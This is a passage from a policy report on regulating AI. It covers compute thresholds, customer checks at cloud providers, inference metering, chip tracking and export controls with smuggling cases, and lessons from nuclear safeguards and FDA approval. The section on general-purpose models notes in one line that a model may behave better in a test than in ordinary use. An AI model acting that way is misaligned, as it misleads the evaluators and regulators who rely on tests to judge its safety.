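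The EU has struggled to update its threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on local companies. Experts including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported that a change was tentatively scheduled for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to one, even though tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months. Heim and Koessler are right that efficiency gains arrive gradually, but that helps only if officials update the threshold at a similar pace.

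Proposals for international agreements disagree even more widely about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such proposals, four of which specify thresholds. Their limits for banning a training run range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The lowest limit would have prohibited Kimi K2's training run, while two of the proposals would have allowed a run as large as Grok 4's under a licence or monitoring.

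### Checking who rents the computing power

Banks have to verify their customers' identities to help prevent money laundering. Several researchers have proposed similar "know your customer" duties for cloud providers. Ansari describes work in which Janet Egan and Lennart Heim favour such a requirement in the United States. Heim and others later proposed that cloud providers keep records, verify what developers report and cut off customers who break the rules.

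In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require identity checks on foreign customers and reports to the government when one of them trained a large model that could assist cyberattacks. The customer checks in SB 1047 would have applied to customers of any nationality.

Identity checks are fairly practical for large training runs. A customer who rents 100,000 chips for a month has usually negotiated a contract, and the provider knows who is paying. The checks work less well if a customer spreads the work among several providers. Ten providers could each supply 10^25 operations without any of them knowing that the total had reached 10^26. Requiring all providers to report to one agency would help, but only if the agency could tell that the customers were connected.

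Smaller clusters outside the cloud are harder to oversee. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Distributed training, which connects many smaller clusters, could remove the need for large ones. Possible responses include monitoring smaller clusters, limiting the memory of unmonitored ones, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Each would make oversight more intrusive, and tracking chips would require a separate system.

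Transformer doubts that secret training would be common, because few companies would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it. This argument is plausible for a company with offices, investors and employees in the country that regulates it, but it applies less well to a foreign government or to anyone who can get a dangerous model for much less money.

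### Metering inference

None of the three threshold regimes Ansari examines, in the EU, the United States and Britain, places any duty on inference compute. A government could meter it, since AI companies already count the tokens in each request for billing. As a rough rule, inference takes two operations per active parameter per token. Kimi K2 therefore uses about 6.4 × 10^10 operations per token, and its total inference compute exceeds its training compute after processing about 46 trillion tokens.

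A limit on total inference would be a poor way to find dangerous users. Suppose someone asked K2 to make 1,000 attempts at breaking into a network, each using 100,000 tokens. The attempts would take 6.4 × 10^18 operations, less than a 400,000th of the compute used to train the model. A customer-service chatbot that handled 10,000 conversations a day, at 2,000 tokens each, would use as much in five days. Any limit low enough to catch the attacker would also catch many ordinary businesses.

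Metering could be more useful in combination with other controls. For example, an unusually large amount of reasoning on a single problem might prompt a provider to look more closely, if it also knew who the customer was. Ansari rates 20 tools for overseeing inference by how close each is to practical use. The ratings include:

| Tool | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each request, including those used for reasoning | Deployable now |
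| Linking requests to an identified account | Deployable now |
| Suspending a running deployment | Deployable now |
| Using protected hardware to confirm which model ran | Two to three years away |
| Proving cryptographically that a stated model produced an answer | Five to ten years of research |
| Using the energy consumption of each request as a warning sign | Speculative |

Ansari considers 15 of the 20 tools deployable now, meaning that at least one major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology. A regulator might not be able to rely on the results, however. Counting tokens, for instance, shows how much a customer used, but the regulator would have to trust the provider's records. Ansari finds that none of the 20 would be adequate against a technically capable state that ran the model itself.

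The ratings are also partly a matter of judgement. Ansari assigned all of them, and a second person independently checked only seven. They agreed on five. On the other two, signed records of an agent's actions and monitoring of a model's written reasoning, the second person thought the technology was less ready. Seven ratings are too few to show how reliable the others are.

Existing customer records have gaps as well. According to company documents that Ansari reviewed in May 2026, OpenAI normally kept abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and some approved customers could have their content excluded. Google's standard period was 90 days. An investigator who learned of an attack six months later might find a billing record without the requests that would explain it. Longer retention would help investigators, but companies would also hold more of their customers' private conversations. If someone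 runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, there may be no provider to keep records.

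## Nuclear material, AI chips and the tracking of physical inputs

Compute thresholds are easier to enforce if a government knows where the computing power is. It could find out by tracking chips, much as international inspectors have tracked uranium and plutonium since the 1960s. Nuclear safeguards are the most developed attempt to control a technology through its physical inputs, and decades of experience with them have shown where this approach fails.

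### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries keep their promises about nuclear material. Most countries without nuclear weapons have agreed to safeguards on all the material in their peaceful nuclear activities.

A country first declares each nuclear facility to the agency, describing its layout and the route that material takes through it. The agency then divides the facility into "material balance areas" and chooses where to measure what enters and leaves. The operator keeps accounts for each area, and the country reports every receipt, shipment and loss. Full safeguards start only once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, so they don't cover ore in a mine.

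Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. Inspectors compare the operator's records with the country's reports, count and weigh items, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. The operator also measures its entire stock, usually once a year, and inspectors verify the result. The agency reports its conclusions annually.

Inspectors plan this work around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material with which they can't rule out someone making a bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235). The IAEA also estimates that a country with everything else ready could make bomb components in 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal, or in 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium.

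Lyman (2005) explains in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that the agency's goals reflect this difference. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity of separated plutonium within a month, but allows a year for low-enriched uranium. The advisers who proposed such goals in 1977 called them provisional guidelines rather than requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

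### When the accounts don't balance

At the end of each accounting period, the operator calculates the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

**MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE**

Here *PB* is the opening stock, *X* is the material received, *Y* is the material shipped and *PE* is the stock measured at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 300 kg. Its books show that 400 kg should remain. If the measured stock is only 397 kg, the MUF is 3 kg.

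A store of sealed fuel assemblies should have zero material unaccounted for (MUF), because staff can count the assemblies. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent fuel to extract plutonium, has to measure liquids and powders, and the IAEA expects an error of about 1%. At a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% error is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The loss that inspectors could reliably detect is even larger, because 80 kg is only the typical size of the error (one standard deviation). To keep the chance of a false alarm to no more than 5%, inspectors would have to set the alarm at about 132 kg. Someone would then have to remove about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, for the alarm to have a 95% chance of going off. Lyman cites the physicist Marvin Miller's similar 1990 estimate of 246 kg for Japan's Rokkasho plant. With monthly measurements, and the same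 percentage error on a twelfth of the material, the detectable loss would fall, but only to about 22 kg.

Some plants have taken months or years to detect or explain a gap. At a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for by 1994. Powder had stuck to the equipment, and the operator spent $100 million cleaning and replacing it before announcing in late 1996 that the gap was below 10 kg. In 2005, accounting staff at Britain's Thorp plant noticed the first signs of a leak that had begun about eight months earlier and had spilled roughly 190 kg of plutonium inside the plant. Neither gap seems to have involved theft, but a thief would have had time to make a bomb before anyone resolved it. Seals and cameras partly compensate for poor measurements, since a thief still has to get the plutonium out of the building.

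### Sites that nobody declared

Even perfect accounts cover only the material a country declares. According to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), inspectors learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run an extensive secret weapons programme, partly close to research sites under safeguards. A year later, the International Atomic Energy Agency found that North Korea was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced.

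Until the early 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly checked whether countries' declarations of nuclear material were correct. In 1993 the IAEA began developing ways to check whether they were also complete, which led to the Additional Protocol of 1997. Countries that accept the protocol must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, and give inspectors wider access. Inspectors can also swab surfaces and test the samples for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

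The protocol is voluntary, and Lyman notes that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that it can't guarantee finding every secret site. A chip registry would have the same weakness, because it could show that a company's declared data centres held the right number of chips while other chips ran at an undeclared site.

### Counting chips

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate items. They also come from very few companies, mainly Nvidia and TSMC, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro build them into servers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that each item on the main international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

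The 10^26 threshold in California's and New York's laws gives a sense of how many chips matter. At the 40% of peak speed assumed earlier, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the number of chips for a 90-day training run is:

**10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000**

The 32,000 chips would fill about 4,000 servers with eight chips each. Calling that number a "significant quantity" would be misleading, because a developer can use fewer chips for longer. About 8,000 could finish the same run in a year. Chips can also be reused to train other models, whereas a bomb uses up its plutonium.

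Regulators could track chips in three main ways, and the technology for them is at very different stages.

| Tool | What it would record | Closest nuclear equivalent | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Each chip's identity, owner, location and sales | The operator's accounts | Manufacturers have serial numbers and sales records, but there is no international registry |
| Location check | How quickly a chip answers a server in a known place | Seals and cameras | Probably feasible; a US bill would allow regulators to require it |
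| On-chip meter | How much work a chip has done, and perhaps for which training run | Measurements of material flowing through a plant | Mostly research proposals |

A location check relies on the speed of signals in optical fibre, which is about 200 km per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km, which rules out mainland China. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy. The chip also needs a secret key, so that another computer can't answer for it.

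A meter could be simpler than a complete record of a chip's work. Belfield describes a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly selected chips. If a chip doesn't reply in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about its work.

### US export controls in December 2026

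The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in other countries. A rule to address this took effect on 19 November 2026. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the rule brings the controls on remote access closer to those on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

The rule covers data centres that provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo, including their foreign subsidiaries. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to such a data centre, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 scores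 15,824, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At the useful speed assumed above, that many H100s would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and over ten years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore affects projects far smaller than the training runs that California's SB 53 covers.

The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already serve them above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts some commercial recommendation systems. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's statements about the legality of earlier remote access "contestable", so companies may challenge them.

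The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the US. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary considers these countries unusually likely to be used to divert chips elsewhere. The rule formally ends most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from January 2025 that the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

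Some direct sales to China remain legal. The US government allows Nvidia to sell its H200 chip there case by case, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The H200 is one generation older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### How many chips reach China anyway?

Nobody has a reliable count of the restricted Nvidia chips in China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that enough have ended up there to draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips, more than 20 times the number needed for the 90-day training run.

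They also find at least $11 billion in suspicious trade in 2026 by comparing customs records. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears in Taiwan's figures as an export to Malaysia and in China's as an import from Taiwan. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China.

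This gap doesn't prove smuggling, because ordinary servers can legally take the same route. Prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia were worth about $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which Nanos and colleagues argue is far too high for ordinary machines.

The estimate could still be too high, because some expensive servers may have been legal exports, or too low, because customs data can't show chips that Chinese companies rent abroad or that smugglers declare as something else. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, keeps some of its sources private, so outsiders can't check the full calculation. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024.

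Prosecutors have established much smaller amounts. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas by a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner over a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. That is about 1.5% of SemiAnalysis's figure for trade in 2026.

### The Megaspeed affair

US authorities suspect that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped move Nvidia chips to China. The company reportedly made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson). The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and federal agents inspected the company in person. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

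Singapore opened its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). No charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026).

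The case drew much more attention that month, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly stepped down after reports of a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive. On 3 December he told senators, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

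At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, named three ways around the controls: smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location checks could help against the first two, because the chips end up somewhere they shouldn't be. They don't help against remote access, because a rented chip stays where its owner declared it, so regulators need to know who the customer is. Export rules are also hard to apply to chips that never leave the United States. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

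### A law on location checks

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way of detecting illegal diversion. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose among several methods, including location signals and visits to the buyer's premises.

Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" visits. If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can hide the evidence, which is why nuclear inspectors make some visits at random or at short notice. The objection is sensible, but the Commerce Department could probably meet it by not announcing its visits.

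In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Even if Nvidia can build the feature, nobody has yet shown how well it would work against a determined smuggler.

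The bill is one of three on chip exports that congressional leaders plan to attach to the annual defence bill. Scott backed the plan on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), and Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Another would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the three had become law as of 5 December.

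### Uranium and chips compared

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | They give off radiation and leave traces that inspectors can find | A single chip is easy to hide, but 32,000 need roughly 50 to 65 megawatts of power |
| Civilian use | Mainly reactors and research, with relatively few owners | Businesses, universities and governments in most countries |
| Substitutes | A nuclear bomb can't work without fissile material | Older chips, other companies' chips or more efficient training |
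| Ageing | Half of a stock of plutonium-239 remains after 24,000 years | Newer chips make old ones uncompetitive within several years |

A leak does less lasting damage to chip controls than to nuclear ones, because a stock of smuggled chips falls behind the frontier unless smugglers keep adding to it, whereas stolen plutonium stays dangerous for thousands of years. However, at the rate of algorithmic improvement cited earlier, about 2.5-fold a year, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need only about 5,000 in two years. Chip controls may therefore delay a capability without preventing it.

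Chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like uranium itself, in that chips and centrifuges are both reusable equipment that can make either a harmless product or a dangerous one. Inspectors at an enrichment plant check what the centrifuges produce as well as whether they are all there, but counting chips shows only whether any are missing. A model's weights are also much easier to move than uranium, since someone can copy them over the internet without changing the number of chips in any registry.

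### An IAEA for AI

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would promote access to AI and check whether each country properly oversees its largest training runs. Under a separate agreement, only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. The proposal is based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire such weapons, while keeping access to peaceful nuclear technology.

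This would give countries a practical reason to join, which most proposals for international AI rules lack. It might also be manageable, because Belfield expects that only 5 to 10 companies can afford frontier training. Belfield accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of chips, because scaling stopped working, algorithms improved greatly or companies could spread training across many sites. Kimi K2 was already trained with only about a thirtieth of Belfield's 10^26 FLOP threshold.

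A bigger problem is that the nuclear bargain largely exempts the most powerful countries. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises let inspectors choose only from facilities they have offered. Two of those five, the United States and China, also train most of the world's frontier models. If they insisted on a similar exemption for AI, the agency would spend its time inspecting countries that matter much less.

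The offer of chips is also a weak incentive for China, which is building its own chip industry, and the United States would have to promise China access to the technology it is now trying to withhold. The IAEA can't force a country to comply either. It can refer violations to the UN Security Council, but China and the United States both have a veto there.

Critics can also object that the agency would have no clear act to forbid. The IAEA looks for nuclear material diverted from peaceful use, but governments haven't agreed on what would make a training run unacceptable. Belfield's design partly avoids this problem by leaving decisions about individual models to national regulators. The agency would only have to check that those regulators knew about every large run and had assessed its risks.

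A chip registry could start before such an agency exists, and Belfield proposes it as the first step towards the agreement on chip imports. The United States, Taiwan and a few other governments have enough influence over the supply chain to set one up without China's consent. The registry wouldn't cover chips that Chinese companies make in China, and it would become less useful as those companies made more chips there.

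## Drugs and medical devices as precedents for pre-market approval

Tracking chips can help a regulator find out where someone might train a large model, but not whether the finished model is safe to release. Drug regulators judge the finished product. In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has examined evidence that the drug is safe and works. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the company may go further.

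Proposals to treat AI the same way became common in 2023. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes several, including one from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told a Senate hearing that models should have to pass specific tests before deployment.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. It then applies to the FDA to test the drug in people, and can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. An ethics board must also review each trial's plan. Trials usually come in three phases. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a British study of whether the FDA's methods suit AI, gives their typical sizes and lengths.

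| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 100 | Several months | Find a safe dose |
| 2 | Up to several hundred people with the disease | Up to two years | See whether the drug works and what side effects it has |
| 3 | Up to 3,000 | One to four years | Confirm the benefit and look for less common harms |

The company and the FDA agree in advance on each trial's endpoints, the outcomes that will show whether the drug works. Otherwise the company could measure many outcomes and report only the best result. If it tested a useless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, there would be a 64% chance of at least one apparent success.

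The company then applies for approval, and the FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* says reviewers check whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the company can manufacture it properly. The FDA aims to decide on a new drug within ten months of accepting the application, or six months for a priority drug.

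A company can start its trials if the FDA doesn't respond within 30 days, but it can't sell the drug until the FDA approves its final application, so only the second step is an approval in the strict sense.

The approved label lists the drug's uses, doses and known risks. Once the drug is on sale, the FDA collects reports of side effects and can require more trials or stronger warnings, or take the drug off the market.

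Drug development takes 10 to 15 years, and only about 10% of drugs that enter phase 1 win approval, according to figures cited in *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* examines 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. Their median direct cost was $150 million. Including the cost of capital and of failed drugs raises the median to $708 million, and failed drugs account for most of the increase. The mean on that basis was $1.31 billion, because a few drugs cost far more than the rest. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, put the mean for 2000 to 2018 at $879.3 million, on a similar basis.

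These figures overstate the cost of regulation, since companies would run some trials anyway. But Carpenter and Ezell point out that the required experiments cost much more than the agency's decision. Halving the review time would save a few months in a process that lasts more than a decade.

### Why approval works for drugs

Drug approval depends on the product staying the same. A tablet in a pharmacy contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trial, so researchers can combine the experience of thousands of patients. If the molecule changed every month, last year's results would be weak evidence about this year's drug.

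Approval also depends on a defined use, which determines whom to test and what benefit to weigh against the harm. Severe nausea might be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a headache pill. The FDA can measure benefits and harms reasonably well because doctors have studied deaths, tumour growth and liver damage for decades. Carpenter and Ezell accept that a drug could in theory go wrong in any number of ways, but say that in practice regulators know where to look for most of them.

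The FDA controls access to the market. The AI Now Institute considers this the main source of the agency's power, since a large company might treat a fine as a business expense but can't earn anything from a drug it isn't allowed to sell. Insurers and pharmacies help enforce the approval requirement because they rarely cover or stock unapproved drugs. Companies also have reason to stay on good terms with the FDA, since much of their future profit depends on drugs it hasn't reviewed yet.

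### Devices that resemble older devices

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as bandages, can go on sale without a review. Most Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, need 510(k) clearance. The company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate, and often needs no new clinical trial. Devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate can use the De Novo route, which requires direct evidence and creates a category that companies can cite for later devices. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, generally need full pre-market approval.

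Nearly all AI devices have used 510(k). IntuitionLabs, a software company, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices on 5 September 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) went through 510(k), 40 through De Novo and 21 through full approval. The share was the same at the end of 2025, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. The FDA warns that its list isn't comprehensive. The total is weak evidence that full approval can handle AI, because only 61 of the devices were authorized without relying on a predicate.

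The ASR XL, a metal hip made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, shows how a chain of equivalence can fail. DePuy began selling it in the United States in 2005, after getting 510(k) clearance without a clinical trial. Its metal ball turned inside a metal cup, and wear could release particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. Researchers later traced its chain of predicates back more than 50 years, through 95 devices. Surgeons had already abandoned some of the earlier metal hips in the chain because too many failed.

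DePuy recalled the ASR XL and a related implant in August 2010, by which time surgeons had put them into about 93,000 people worldwide. British data showed that 12 to 13% needed replacing within five years, which would mean 11,000 to 12,000 repeat operations worldwide. Australia's national registry of joint replacements had identified an unusually high failure rate in 2007. In 2016 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal total hip implants to apply for full approval.

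Small differences between versions add up. If each new version of a device fails 5% more often than the one before, a modest study won't detect the difference, but after 20 versions the failure rate is 2.65 times the original. The Ada Lovelace Institute calls a similar drift away from the originally approved use "predicate creep". Such drift would be a particular danger for AI models, because developers can release 20 versions in a few years. A regulator could limit it by comparing each version with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor.

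### Updating an AI device

A hip implant changes little after surgery, but a company may want to retrain an AI device every few months. The FDA therefore lets companies submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, their risks and how the company will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, though a new use still needs one. The first plans date from 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

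For example, a plan might let a company retrain software that detects strokes if each new version finds at least 92% of the strokes in 500 test scans. A version whose true detection rate was 91% would still pass about a quarter of the time. If the company tested five such versions, each on fresh scans, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one would pass. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require the company to report all of them.

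Change control plans partly solve the problem of deciding what counts as a new model, because the company and the regulator agree in advance which updates need permission. They work best for a device with one job and a clear measure of success. An update that makes a general-purpose model better at programming might also make it better at breaking into computers, and nobody could list all such effects beforehand.

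The FDA already faces the difficulty of evaluating medical devices built on general-purpose models. MedTech Dive reports that these devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for anyone to test. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA suggested a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on physician training, with benchmark tests followed by clinical confirmation, according to the law firm Katten.

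Covington explains that the device's manufacturer would have to evaluate the finished device, not the general-purpose model inside it. The model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA information for device makers to cite in their applications. But the developer could also update the model, which could change how a device behaves even if its maker had changed nothing. The FDA asked how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, and whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold if the device is monitored more closely afterwards. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *GenAI* that the agency received more than 500 comments. The answers could eventually help regulators outside medicine too, but the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers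 to act on them.

### What approval misses

The FDA approves a drug for the uses on its label, but doctors can legally prescribe it for others. A study of 160 common drugs prescribed by American office-based doctors in 2001 found that 21% of prescriptions were for these off-label uses, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support. Off-label prescribing can be reasonable, since children and people with rare diseases may have no approved alternative. But because the FDA hasn't approved these uses, protecting patients depends partly on doctors' judgement, backed by licensing and the threat of lawsuits.

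Trials can also miss serious harms. If a side effect affects one person in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including even one case. More common harms can go unnoticed too if they look like ordinary illness, as happened with the painkiller Vioxx.

The FDA approved Vioxx in 1999. In a trial of about 8,000 patients soon afterward, people who took it had more heart attacks than people who took naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck, which made Vioxx, suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. The FDA added the heart risks to the Vioxx label in 2002, but the drug stayed on sale until September 2004, when Merck withdrew it because of a placebo-controlled trial. In that trial, there were 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients per year with Vioxx and 0.78 with the placebo.

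By then more than 80 million people had taken Vioxx. An FDA scientist, David Graham, estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Yet a doctor with 50 patients on the drug would have expected only about one extra case every three years, and couldn't have told it apart from heart disease with other causes. Incident reports from AI users would have the same weakness. They might reveal a strange new kind of failure, but not a modest increase in something that already happens often, such as fraud.

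Regulators also lose much of their influence once a product is on sale, because a company that is already earning money from it has much less reason to finish further studies quickly. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

Stricter review would catch more of these problems, but delay also leads to deaths. If a drug would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, each extra month of review means about 830 more deaths. Investigators can often identify the people a bad drug has harmed, but hardly ever those who died waiting for a good one, so a regulator may get more blame for approving a drug too soon than for approving it too late. Caution can also prevent terrible harm. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the FDA refused to approve thalidomide, which caused deformities in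 about 20,000 children worldwide whose mothers took it while pregnant.

The FDA can move faster when it has to. It authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, three weeks after the application. It also approves many drugs on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, without waiting to see if patients live longer. Patients get these drugs sooner, but some may turn out not to work, which makes unfinished follow-up studies a bigger problem.

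### Would approval work for general-purpose models?

A general-purpose model meets some of the conditions for drug approval much better than others.

| Condition | Drugs | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed product | The trial and the pharmacy use the same molecule | Developers and customers can retrain the model or connect it to new tools |
| Defined use | The label lists approved uses | Almost any task that involves text, images or code |
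| Measurable harm | Most side effects are of known kinds | Tests exist for some dangerous capabilities, but not for every serious risk |
| Known companies | Each drug has a sponsor | True at the frontier, less so as training gets cheaper |
| Control of the market | Pharmacies and insurers help to enforce approval | Strong while the developer runs the model, weak once anyone can download it |

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles are enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Drug regulators have large samples and well-defined harms, whereas AI testers have to imagine what might go wrong and may overlook something important. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for instance, regulators ran stress tests that didn't consider a severe enough fall in house prices. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

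Another difference is that a model can be dangerous before its release. A failed drug usually goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased model's weights and use them. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a company should need approval earlier, such as before a large training run. The drug system offers a partial precedent, since companies have to apply before they test a drug in people.

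The AI Now Institute thinks the FDA's approach suits particular applications best. A regulator can check whether software detects strokes, but may never be able to list all the harms a general-purpose model could cause. For those models, the institute suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better guide. The institute would still require developers to document general-purpose models so that regulators can evaluate the products built on them.

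The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends an approval gate for the general-purpose model as well, because one flaw can spread to thousands of products. In high-risk fields, it would add a second gate for the application. The two institutes agree on much, including the need for better documentation and close review of risky applications. They differ mainly on whether testers can identify enough of the risks before they know how people will use the model.

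Whether regulators should approve models or regulate their applications probably depends on the danger. Testers can try to find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the result matters for any product that contains the model. But they can't tell in advance whether it will treat loan applicants fairly, because that depends on the bank's data and how staff use the model's advice. This favours requiring approval of general-purpose models only for a short list of severe risks and covering other risks with rules on applications.

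Pre-market approval could be worthwhile even with imperfect tests, because it makes companies produce evidence. The AI Now Institute argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The institute also wants AI developers to show that their products work, so that regulators can weigh the benefits against the risks. This requirement is reasonable for an application with one purpose, but a general-purpose model has too many benefits to measure in a trial.

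The expense could also drive out smaller developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that costly drug trials favour large companies and can lead to high prices, and suggests lighter requirements for small developers with few users. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works partly because a regulator has a manageable number of companies to watch. A policy that created hundreds of frontier developers would make each of them harder to oversee.

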